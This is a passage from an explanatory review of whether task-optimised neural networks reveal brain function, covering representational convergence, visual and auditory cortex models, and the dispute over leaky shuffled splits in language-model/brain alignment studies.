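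Braun and colleagues also asked what might push a network towards a task-specific representation. Resistance to noise in the weights does, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the input don't. An error in an output weight is multiplied by the hidden activity it acts on, and an error in an input weight is multiplied by the output weight that follows, so activity that serves no purpose makes the network more sensitive to these errors. The last column of the table gives the added squared error for uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, as a multiple of a small noise variance that is the same for every weight, and it is lowest for the sum-only network. Since real synapses are noisy, this is a plausible reason for brains to have task-specific representations, though the need to resist weight noise is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from the task.

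The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its hidden responses into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training images. They could also alter the representation while keeping the function exactly the same, for example by duplicating units or adding units with no outgoing weights. Such changes need spare units, which the theorems in *Contravariance Theory* rule out. The two papers are therefore compatible, and which one better describes a brain depends largely on how much spare capacity the brain has.

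### What biology might add

Even when a network's weights are as small as possible, its hidden responses can still be rotated, which changes what every neuron responds to. Whittington and Dorrell argue that brains lack this freedom because neurons cannot fire at negative rates and firing uses energy.

Suppose two neurons represent two independent quantities, *u* and *v*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron can represent one quantity, or both can represent mixtures, (*u* + *v*)/√2 and (*u* − *v*)/√2. If firing rates could be negative, the average squared activity, summed over both neurons, would be 2/3 either way. To keep the rates from going negative, each neuron needs a constant baseline. The baseline is 1 if each neuron represents its own quantity, but √2 for the mixtures, because they can fall to −√2. With these baselines, the summed average is 8/3 for separate neurons and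 14/3 for mixed ones, which is 75% higher.

This works because the combinations of *u* and *v* fill a square. If they filled a disc, every rotation would need the same baseline, so using separate neurons for *u* and *v* would not reduce it. Whittington and Dorrell generalise this point to explain why some neurons are specialised in some situations but not others.

Details of the input can also change the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task in which a network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A third input also indicates the answer, by a margin that can vary. When the margin is large, the trained network reads the third input with two neurons. When it is small, the network uses four neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs. The researchers who devised the task attributed this switch to how fast each solution is learned, while Whittington and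 Dorrell show that minimising energy use alone would produce it. Under either explanation, networks trained to give the same answers can learn different algorithms if their inputs differ, so "the same task" has to include the same inputs.

Whittington and Dorrell call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their best examples come from navigation and the prefrontal cortex, where researchers have a fairly clear idea of the computation. In vision, researchers often don't know the task.

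### Thousands of recurrent networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) tested convergence directly by training 2,880 recurrent networks on each of three tasks. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four penalties on large weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points. In one task, the network had to remember the most recent pulse, +1 or −1, on each of three channels.

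The first analysis compared the geometry of the networks' activity, using CKA and a method that finds the best-correlated combinations of each network's main directions of variation. The networks grouped by architecture and activation function, even though all of them performed the task well. In one case, a trained network was more similar to two untrained networks than to a trained network with a different activation function. A high score on these measures can therefore reflect the type of unit more than the task.

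The dynamics were more alike. A fixed point is a state in which a network would stay if its input stopped changing. The networks stored each of the eight combinations of three two-valued memories at a stable fixed point, and unstable fixed points between them directed activity from one to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew this as a graph of which points lead to which, and the graphs were very similar across architectures. They left out networks with an unusual number of fixed points, under 10% of the total, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was. Agreement was weaker in a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals. All the architectures used roughly a line of fixed points, but its structure varied with the activation function, and the more complex architectures spread the sum over many more directions of activity.

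The shared fixed points could come from the task or from the way researchers usually train networks. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) separates these possibilities by training networks one after another and penalising each for activity that a linear mapping could predict from the activity of earlier networks. The later networks still performed the tasks, but they held information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of at fixed points. Some did better under difficult conditions that they hadn't been trained on. So these tasks don't require fixed points, although ordinary training favours them. A brain that also uses fixed points may share this bias towards them, which is a different finding from sharing the task.

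Ordinary training can also produce different solutions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, and recommends repeating the training before treating any feature as part of the mechanism. When different structures perform the same function, this is usually called degeneracy.

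*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines how task difficulty affects variation among solutions. According to *Contravariance Theory*, it found that harder tasks made the dynamics more similar across training runs but the weights more different. This supports the contravariance principle for dynamics but not for weights. It also suggests that the simple tasks common in these experiments may exaggerate how much solutions vary. *Contravariance Theory* therefore recommends that neuroscientists use hard, natural tasks instead of simplified ones.

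### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition of the numbers 0 to 58 and found two algorithms. Both start by placing each number *a* on a circle at the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the number of positions on the clock, and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing.

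The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had discovered, adds the two angles using the identities

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The algorithm then gives each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest when *c* is correct. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, and a transformer's attention can do this.

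The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2))

For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. Doubling the angle gives 30°, the right answer. ReLU units can do the doubling approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The score for each answer is

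|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

The extra factor at the front is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, even though the two pairs have different sums. Networks get around this by using several circles with different spacings. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% when they kept three.

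This factor also makes the algorithms distinguishable, because only the pizza's scores should depend on the distance between *a* and *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where low values indicate a pizza. The value was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with normal attention. For single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs. The clock formula, which was wrong for this network, still explained about 75%, so someone who had tested only that formula could easily have taken it for a reasonable match.

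The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Weak attention produced pizzas and strong attention produced clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved towards stronger attention as the networks got wider. But these results cover only the networks that placed the numbers on clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, so how often it appears probably depends on the set-up and on how strictly researchers define a circle.

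Later papers dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two versions of one procedure, which it compares to finding a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same spacing narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out one. The paper shows that the number of groups needed grows only with the logarithm of *p*.

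Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock doesn't occur naturally at all. They model the summed input to a first-layer neuron as

cos(*wa* + *φ₁*) + cos(*wb* + *φ₂*)

If each neuron has *φ₁* equal to *φ₂*, the responses of a group fill a flat disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If *φ₁* and *φ₂* are independent, the responses form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither shape is the circle that the clock algorithm predicts. In hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found mostly discs, whether attention was constant or normal. They also found a disc in a network that Zhong's team had published as a clock, where two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the group's responses.

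This is good evidence that the two types of network have the same representation in the first layer, but it doesn't by itself explain why Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 in one network and 0.85 in the other. The more abstract description from McCracken and colleagues may be right too, but it won't settle a claim about a component. For example, whether attention multiplies the inputs depends on the particular version that a network uses, and several explanations can fit even one network.

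### Differences between animals

If identical networks can reach different solutions, animals might too. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan and colleagues, 2025) reports that rats trained on the same task appear to use different mechanisms. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* notes that animals in controlled experiments vary in behaviour and neural activity because they use different strategies.

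A brain area may therefore have no single mechanism for a model to match. A model could match one rat well and another badly without being wrong about the task. Pooling neurons from several rats could produce a description of a mechanism that no rat has. Real differences between the animals would also make the NeuroAI Turing Test easier to pass.

Researchers would do better to compare the range of solutions among trained networks with the range among animals, matching individual networks to individual animals where possible. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* found that a network's activity during the ordinary task partly predicted its class of solution. If that also holds for animals, researchers could sort them by mechanism before comparing them with a model.

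## Predicting recorded activity in vision and hearing

Most of the evidence that task-optimised models resemble brains comes from vision and hearing, where researchers usually measure the match by linear predictivity on held-out pictures or sounds.

### Object recognition in monkeys

Primates recognise objects with a chain of brain areas called the ventral visual stream, which runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neuroscientists already had good models of V1 neurons but could not predict the responses of neurons in V4 and IT nearly as well. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, looked for networks that recognised objects well and then tested whether they also predicted the neurons' responses.

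The recordings came from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4 in two macaques. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in position, size and angle and appeared against unrelated backgrounds.

The first experiment used thousands of small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. Each network had 57 design parameters, such as the number of layers. Its filter weights were drawn at random from ranges set by these parameters, with no training by back-propagation. The researchers sampled 2,016 designs at random, found 2,043 by searching for designs that recognised objects well, and found 1,876 by searching directly for designs that predicted IT activity well.

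In all three groups, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT activity better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those selected for recognition. The best recognisers predicted IT activity as well as the networks selected for predicting it. No single design parameter, such as receptive field size, came close to explaining the pattern.

Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network by searching for good combinations of smaller ones, using objects and categories that were not in the test. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The third layer explained 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4, which supplies most of IT's input, and predicted V4 better than the top or bottom layer did. This result is more surprising than the match in IT because nobody had selected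 the third layer to resemble V4.

To test whether an object's category is enough to predict IT activity, the researchers used a hypothetical model given the correct category label for every object. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and it explained almost nothing in V4.

Yamins and colleagues took their results to suggest that "a process of biological performance optimization directly shaped neural mechanisms". This is the strongest kind of claim, one about what the area was optimised for. Their comparisons are evidence against poor recognisers, older hand-designed models and bare category labels as models of the area. But they did not test a network optimised equally well for another visual task, so they could not say how often a match would appear if the claim were false.

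### Words and music in human hearing

Kell, Yamins and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to auditory cortex, whose organisation was less settled, in *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses*. They trained a network on two-second clips with background noise, converted into a form that imitates the output of the inner ear. It learned to identify which of 587 words occurred in the middle of a speech clip and which of 41 genres a music clip belonged to. They tried nearly 200 architectures and then tested where the network should split into speech and music branches. They chose the latest split that did not hurt performance, which left seven shared layers followed by five in each branch.

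The network recognised words about as well as people did, and the same kinds of noise impaired both. Across conditions, its accuracy accounted for 92% of the variance in human accuracy. The match was weaker for genres, where the network's pattern of confusions accounted for 25% of the variance in the human pattern.

Kell and colleagues compared their trained network with brain scans of people listening to 165 natural sounds, most of them neither speech nor music. They fitted the mapping on half the sounds and tested it on the rest. In the median voxel (a small block of tissue that the scanner measures as one unit), the trained network explained 69.9% of the variance after correction for noise, and a standard model made of fixed sound filters explained 55.1%. An untrained control with the same architecture did worse than both, though it explained a substantial share.

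The researchers also measured 57 architectures at 14 points during training, or 798 networks in all. Networks that performed better on their task tended to predict the recorded activity better, with a rank correlation of 0.87 for networks trained on words and 0.85 for those trained on genres.

Kell and colleagues used these results to argue that human auditory cortex is a hierarchy. Intermediate layers of the network best predicted primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers best predicted the areas around it. The pattern remained when the researchers left out speech and music but disappeared in the untrained control. The model's deeper layers also responded more to changing sounds than to steady, noise-like ones. This led to a prediction that the brain would show the same preference, and the scans showed it outside primary auditory cortex but not within it.

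This is fairly good evidence that responses become more complex away from primary auditory cortex. It doesn't show that one area feeds the next, because showing that would require knowing the connections between them. It is weaker evidence about which tasks shaped the cortex. Kell and colleagues chose the genre task mainly because millions of labelled clips were available, and human hearing presumably did not evolve to distinguish musical genres. Yet performance on the genre task tracked how well a network predicted cortical responses almost as closely as performance on the word task did.

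Comparing the two branches gives more specific evidence. The word branch better predicted speech-selective voxels, and the genre branch better predicted music-selective ones. But the word branch learned from speech and the genre branch from music, so the difference could come from the training sounds as much as from the tasks.

### Many kinds of network score alike

After the method had spread, researchers began comparing many models at once. A group set up the Brain-Score website in 2018 to rank vision models, and The Transmitter counted more than 200 of them. These comparisons let researchers ask which features of a network raise its score.

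*What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, an early study, compared how well 72 networks predicted brain scans covering 16 regions of the human visual system. Even stark differences in architecture had very little effect on how well the networks predicted the scans, but the training task had clear effects. Networks from different sources usually differ in several ways at once, so an apparent effect of the task may come from the training images.

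In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (2024), Conwell, Prince and colleagues chose models that allowed controlled comparisons. An earlier version, *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, describes 224 of them. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in high-level human visual cortex about equally well. So did networks trained only on images and networks trained to match images with text. According to the summary in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), the most consistent influence was the variety of images a network had learned from, or its "visual diet".

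Conwell and colleagues also found clear differences between the representations of models with similarly high scores, and suggested that the usual mappings may be too flexible. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) identified which layer of a network best predicts each part of the brain. It found that networks with the same architecture but different training could get similar overall scores while distributing computation across their layers very differently. The layers of a network trained to match images with captions followed the order of the visual areas, but those of some networks trained to classify or segment images did not.

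Another possible explanation is that networks trained on natural images share certain dimensions (directions of activity), and that these account for their similarity to the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions most similar to human brain activity were those that the networks shared. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions made little difference to its similarity to the brain.

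This supports the idea that networks converge, but it makes a brain area's task harder to identify. If the shared dimensions produce most of the match, networks trained on many different tasks will match too, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. The task could still affect the score through smaller dimensions, but a measure of overall similarity gives those little weight.

The agreement between models also depends partly on how it is measured. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 convolutional networks with human brain scans using RSA, which involves no fitted mapping. The networks fully captured the lower-level representation of real objects but not the higher-level one. For artificial objects, they captured neither level fully, regardless of their architecture or training. Yamins and colleagues had reported an RSA match with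 IT close to the noise ceiling, but they calculated it after fitting the network's outputs to the neurons. The two studies also used different species and recordings, so fitting may not explain the whole difference.

Other researchers have used similar evidence to support the idea that visual cortex was optimised for temporal prediction, in which sensory neurons learn to predict the immediate future from the recent past. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* reports that a model trained this way predicted V1 responses to natural films as well as or better than models trained on image recognition. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a recurrent successor that was closer to mouse visual cortex than the alternatives tested with it. Object recognition and temporal prediction could both have shaped the visual system, perhaps in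 different areas, so a good score for either one does little to exclude the other.

### Larger models and more data

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) asked in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* whether the match would keep improving as models grew. They trained over 600 models from scratch under controlled conditions, varying the architecture, network size and number of training images. The neural scores came from recordings in V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural score measured whether a model confused the same objects as primates did on 240 test images.

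They described the match *S* as a function of *C*, the number of arithmetic operations used in training divided by 10¹³:

behavioural match: *S* = 1 − 1.4*C*^−0.06

neural match: *S* = 0.48 − 0.55*C*^−0.16

As *C* grows, the last term in each formula shrinks towards zero, so the behavioural curve rises towards 1 and the neural curve towards 0.48. The table gives values calculated from these rounded formulas.

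| Training operations | Behavioural match | Neural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²³ | 0.65 | 0.47 |

Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²³ operations raises the behavioural score by 0.26 but the neural score by only 0.05, so behaviour can improve without an equal improvement in the neural match. The behavioural score also improves slowly. With an exponent of 0.06, halving its remaining gap takes roughly 100,000 times as much computation, so the prediction that models will eventually match behaviour perfectly is a very long extrapolation.

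More training data improved the match to neural activity more than larger networks did. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times the computation would be about five times the data and twice the parameters. Training on handwritten digits barely improved the match, and training on images of places helped less than training on general collections of object images. Some untrained convolutional networks already matched neural activity closely, while transformers needed much more data to catch up. With enough data, the architectures reached similar levels.

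The levelling-off may be partly due to the recordings. Gokce and Schrimpf's scores for V4 and IT rely on the macaque dataset that Feather and colleagues consider nearly exhausted, because models already come close to the consistency between animals. This explanation applies to only part of the neural score, which also includes V1 and V2.

In a follow-up study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf widened the range of recordings to eight datasets, including brain scans and electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the head. They again report saturation as training on the task grows, so a peculiarity of one dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, many networks even lost the correspondence between the order of their layers and the order of visual areas as they and their training sets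 grew, although the network trained on captions improved.

### Models fitted directly to recordings

Researchers can train a network to reproduce recorded neural activity directly, instead of training it on a task and hoping that it resembles the brain. Such a model is useful for predicting how neurons will respond to new stimuli. But its training doesn't include a hypothesis about what the neurons are for, so its good predictions don't support any such hypothesis.

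In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) asked whether the stages inside a leading model of this kind were organised like the retina and V1. Wang and colleagues had trained the model in 2025 on recordings from the visual cortex of many mice watching natural videos. A ten-layer convolutional encoder processes the video, a recurrent module combines information over time, and a readout fitted separately for each mouse predicts the responses of individual neurons.

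The researchers showed the model moving gratings and flow patterns and compared its activity with earlier recordings from mice. One comparison used decoding manifolds, in which each point represents a stimulus and stimuli that evoke similar activity lie close together. To make one, the researchers average each unit's response to a stimulus over time, treat the list of averages, one per unit, as a point in space, and reduce the space to a few main directions.

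An encoding manifold instead has one point for each unit. A unit's position depends on how it responds over time to all the stimuli, so units that respond alike are close together. In the earlier example of network A, which had four stimuli and two units, the decoding manifold is the four corners of a square and the encoding manifold has two points. Rotating the responses by 45 degrees keeps the square's shape but moves the two points, because each unit then responds to a different mixture of stimuli.

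In the mouse retina, the encoding manifold has separate clusters that correspond to known cell types. In V1 it is continuous, with response patterns changing smoothly from one neuron to the next. Bertram and colleagues found neither arrangement in the model's encoder. Many of the encoder's units were strongly active regardless of the stimulus, and the mouse data contained no comparable group.

The recurrent module came closest to V1, with an average score of 0.53 over four similarity measures, including RSA and linear predictivity. The encoder layers scored 0.21 to 0.32. After the recurrent module, the score fell to 0.38 in the readout stage and rose only to 0.48 at the output, even though the output is the part trained to reproduce cortical neurons.

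The readout stage had the encoding manifold least like that of cortex. Its units formed many separate clusters, and almost every cluster came from a single feature map, a set of units that apply the same filter at different positions. The output layer combined these features into a continuous manifold like that of V1, but too many of its units responded only briefly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that the readout predicts neural activity accurately by drawing on many specialised features, which is not how the mouse's cortex appears to work.

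Some of the clustering follows from the convolutional design, since units in one feature map share their weights. The study also covers only one model and a restricted set of stimuli. Even so, it shows that a network can predict recordings well without internal stages that correspond to those of the brain. Similarity scores can also mislead. DSA gave the first encoder layer a high match with the mouse, probably because the repeating stimuli produced loops in the layer's activity that were unrelated to brain-like dynamics.

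### Inferring function from predictivity

Regression can give little or no weight to model features that don't help predict the recordings, so a model can predict a brain area's activity well even if the area doesn't carry all the information the model does. To find out what information IT carries, Yamins and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the recordings. The IT recordings supported object recognition at human levels even when the objects varied greatly in position, size and angle, whereas the V4 recordings did so only when there was little variation.

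The share of variance that a model explains can also be a poor guide to what matters for function. *Representation Biases* describes how some features account for more of a network's activity than others, depending on how complex they are or how often they occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple feature accounts for 90% of an area's variance and a complex one for 10%, but the animal's decisions depend on the complex one. A model with only the simple feature would explain far more variance than a model with only the complex one, despite missing the feature the animal uses.

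Comparing how well networks trained on different tasks predict recorded activity is more informative than one high score. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks trained on many visual tasks with recordings from V1 and V4 to infer what V4 is specialised for. For most tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 came later than the one that best predicted V1. The same layer was best for both areas in the untrained control and in the networks trained to detect edges, solve jigsaws or find vanishing points. The architecture alone therefore does not explain why later layers best predicted V4 for most tasks.

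This kind of comparison can count against a task if networks trained on it predict an area's activity clearly worse than networks with the same architecture and training images but a different task. It can also support a relative claim, such as that V4 is closer to semantic tasks than to edge detection. It cannot show that the area was optimised for the task whose networks predict best, because networks trained on an untested task might predict better. Recordings alone also cannot show that the area computes what the network computes.

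## What else can produce a match

A network can also predict brain activity for reasons that have little to do with its task. The best-documented dispute about this concerns language. Two teams, both of which included Idan Blank, analysed the same recordings and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### The case for next-word prediction

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In the first, ten people read short passages in a brain scanner, one sentence at a time. In the second, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read separate sentences word by word. In the third, five people listened to stories in a scanner. A model's score was the linear predictivity of its best layer, divided by the noise ceiling.

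The best model overall was GPT2-XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word of a text. It reached close to 100% of the ceiling for the passages and the sentences, and 32% for the stories. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better (correlation 0.44). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, showed no such relation. Schrimpf and colleagues called this "computationally explicit evidence that predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension mechanisms" of the brain.

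A score of 100% means only that a model reached the noise ceiling, which was a correlation of 0.32 for the passages, 0.17 for the sentences and 0.20 for the stories. A model that reaches 0.32 explains about 10% of the variance in the recordings, and one that reaches 0.17 explains about 3%. The unexplained variance may be noise, but the explained share is so small that a small non-linguistic signal could make up much of it.

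The comparison with other language tasks is also weaker than it looks. Schrimpf and colleagues kept the weights of existing models fixed and trained only a linear readout for each task, so they measured how useful a model's existing features were for judging grammar. They did not compare networks optimised for grammar with networks optimised for prediction. They acknowledge that retraining many models on many tasks would have been more informative but too expensive.

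### How a shuffled split leaks information

The first objection is to how researchers split the recordings into a training set, used to fit the weights, and a test set. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that earlier studies of these recordings had split the samples at random. In the passage dataset, this often puts three sentences of a passage in the training set and the fourth in the test set.

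Brain responses recorded a few seconds apart tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, such as slow changes in the signal. This can raise a model's score if its activity is also similar for neighbouring sentences. For example, if responses to neighbouring sentences had a hypothetical correlation of 0.3, predicting each response by copying the previous one would give a correlation of 0.3 without using the text. That is 94% of the passage dataset's noise ceiling.

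To measure the leak, the researchers built a baseline called OASM that contains no language. It starts from a table with a row and a column for each sentence, with 1 where a sentence's row meets its own column and 0 elsewhere. They then blurred the table within each passage, so that each sentence also has smaller values in its neighbours' columns. If sentences 1 and 3 are in the training part and sentence 2 is in the test part, the weights fitted to 1 and 3 also contribute to the prediction for 2. If the whole passage is in the test part, no training sentence has a nonzero value in its columns, and OASM can predict only the average response.

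*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) is the final version of the critique. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not predict any of the three datasets significantly better than OASM. With contiguous splits, which keep each passage, sentence or story together, OASM's score necessarily fell to zero. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero, so the leak was not the only source of its match.

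Shuffling also changed which layers scored highest. In the passage dataset, the early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled splits, whereas the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores ranged from −0.60 to −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the activity for the words of a sentence. Anyone who used shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore have chosen a bad one.

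OASM's success doesn't prove that GPT2-XL's shuffled score came from slow changes in the signal. Sentences in the same passage are also about the same subject, so some of the shared variance probably has a linguistic cause. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that a shuffled split cannot separate the two causes.

### Position, word count and fixed word meanings

A match can still have simpler explanations when the splits are contiguous. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from the position of a sentence or word and, for the two scanner datasets, the number of words in each sample. For the passages they added GloVe, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on its use in a large collection of text, so "bank" has the same numbers whether the sentence is about money or a river.

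They then calculated how much of the language model's predictivity the baseline shared:

shared part = 1 − (*R²*(baseline + model) − *R²*(baseline)) / *R²*(model)

Here *R²* is the share of variance explained on held-out data. In an invented example, the language model explains 4% of the variance, the baseline explains 3%, and the two together explain 3.6%. The model adds 0.6 percentage points to the baseline, which is 15% of the 4 points it explains alone, so the other 85% counts as shared. The combination can do worse than the model alone because adding predictors can lower a held-out score when data are scarce.

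| Recordings | Shared with OASM, shuffled splits | Shared with the simple features, contiguous splits | Sites where GPT2-XL adds significantly to the simple features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, scanner | Over 80% | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Sentences, electrodes | Over 50% | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Stories, scanner | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | None |

The shared part reflects what the two predictors have in common, which need not be what drives the brain. In the sentence dataset, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, and the researchers who recorded it interpreted this as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. A counter from 1 to 8 predicts such a rise well, as does a language model, and a correct theory of comprehension might too. These recordings therefore cannot distinguish the explanations, which weakens the original claim but does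 not show that the brain merely counts words.

The same problem affects the debate over whether word meanings or sentence structure produce the match with language models. Researchers had used the passage data to argue about this, but a sentence's position and word count accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained in those data and over 80% of what a set of grammatical features explained. If position and length can account for much of what both explain, the dataset is poorly suited to settling the question.

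### The replies, and what remains of the claim

In June 2025 the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase published a long review of the critique in *Open reviews* (2025). He agreed that shuffled splits had undermined central results of the 2021 study. He worried mainly that readers would apply the criticism to a whole field that had mostly avoided the mistake. Several groups had used contiguous splits for years or tested their models on separate stories.

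Nastase also thought the three datasets were an odd basis for generalising. They are small, and two use short or isolated texts rather than engaging stories. The analyses cover only places that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonwords. A place that responds strongly to every sentence meets this criterion even if its activity hardly varies between sentences, which leaves little variation for a language model to predict.

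In their published critique, Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three datasets and list the choice of brain regions among their limitations. They reviewed 28 studies of other datasets and found only one that had used shuffled splits. They also say that small, noisy datasets can put a large model at a disadvantage against a simple one, because the large model has more weights to fit.

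When the researchers used contiguous splits and left out the fixed word lists, next-word prediction no longer correlated with brain scores on those datasets. GPT2-XL and similar models, which use only the preceding words, no longer beat models that use the words on both sides. But failing to find a correlation in recordings from five or ten people isn't strong evidence that none exists. *Open reviews* cites larger studies that found one, including one with scans of 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed but leaning positive.

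Even where the correlation holds, it may not mean that the brain is optimised to predict words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) examined GPT-2 models, whose layers change gradually from describing the input to predicting the next word. Earlier studies had repeatedly found that layers near the middle match brain activity best, whereas the last layers should match it best if that activity mainly reflected predictions. The paper's alternative explanation is that learning to predict words leads a model to discover features of language that are useful for many purposes, and that the brain uses such features too.

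*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) supports this more modest interpretation. Language models predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, but the variation in prediction score across layers did not follow surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the words before it. The results suggest that the models and the brain may mostly share stable information about words and their meanings.

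Language models do match brain activity, including in studies that avoid the leak, but at present optimisation for next-word prediction seems to be only one of several explanations for the match. *Back to the Feature* proposes looking at which dimensions of a model's activity produce the match instead of reporting a single score. This could at least show whether those dimensions are the ones that carry predictions.

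A shared cause can also produce a match in behaviour. De Varda and colleagues found that language models wrote more "reasoning" text on problems that took people longer to solve, and concluded that the models aligned strongly with human reasoning. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) object in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that this conclusion treats the correlation as causal. Harder problems take longer by almost any method. A person doing long division and a computer repeatedly subtracting the divisor would both need more steps for some sums than for others, though they use different procedures.

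### What an untrained control shows

Schrimpf and colleagues also scored their models before training. GPT2-XL with random weights still averaged about 51% of the noise ceiling across the three datasets, and models that scored well before training tended to score well afterwards. The researchers thought that the transformer architecture itself might resemble the brain, and compared it to the useful structure that evolution might give the cortex before a child learns any language.

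Feghhi and colleagues found that a sentence's position in its passage and its word count accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained network to these two features did not significantly improve the prediction at any recording site. They explained that random weights can carry this information because GPT2-XL adds a particular vector to its input for each position in the text. The vectors are random before training, but position 20 always gets the same one, so sentences in the same place in different passages produce similar activity in the network.

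Sentence length can affect a network's total activity because the activation function mostly suppresses negative inputs and lets positive ones through. The function's output therefore averages above zero even when its random inputs average zero, so if researchers add up the activity for all the words in a sentence, a longer sentence gives a larger total. Both effects come from the architecture but have nothing to do with understanding language.

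An untrained control shows how much training added to a match, but not which part of training mattered. Training changes the scale of a network's activity, the number of directions in which it varies and the features it contains, and learning almost any task on the same text might also change these. A low score for the untrained network therefore does not show that the specific task mattered, while a high score leaves less of the match for the task to explain.

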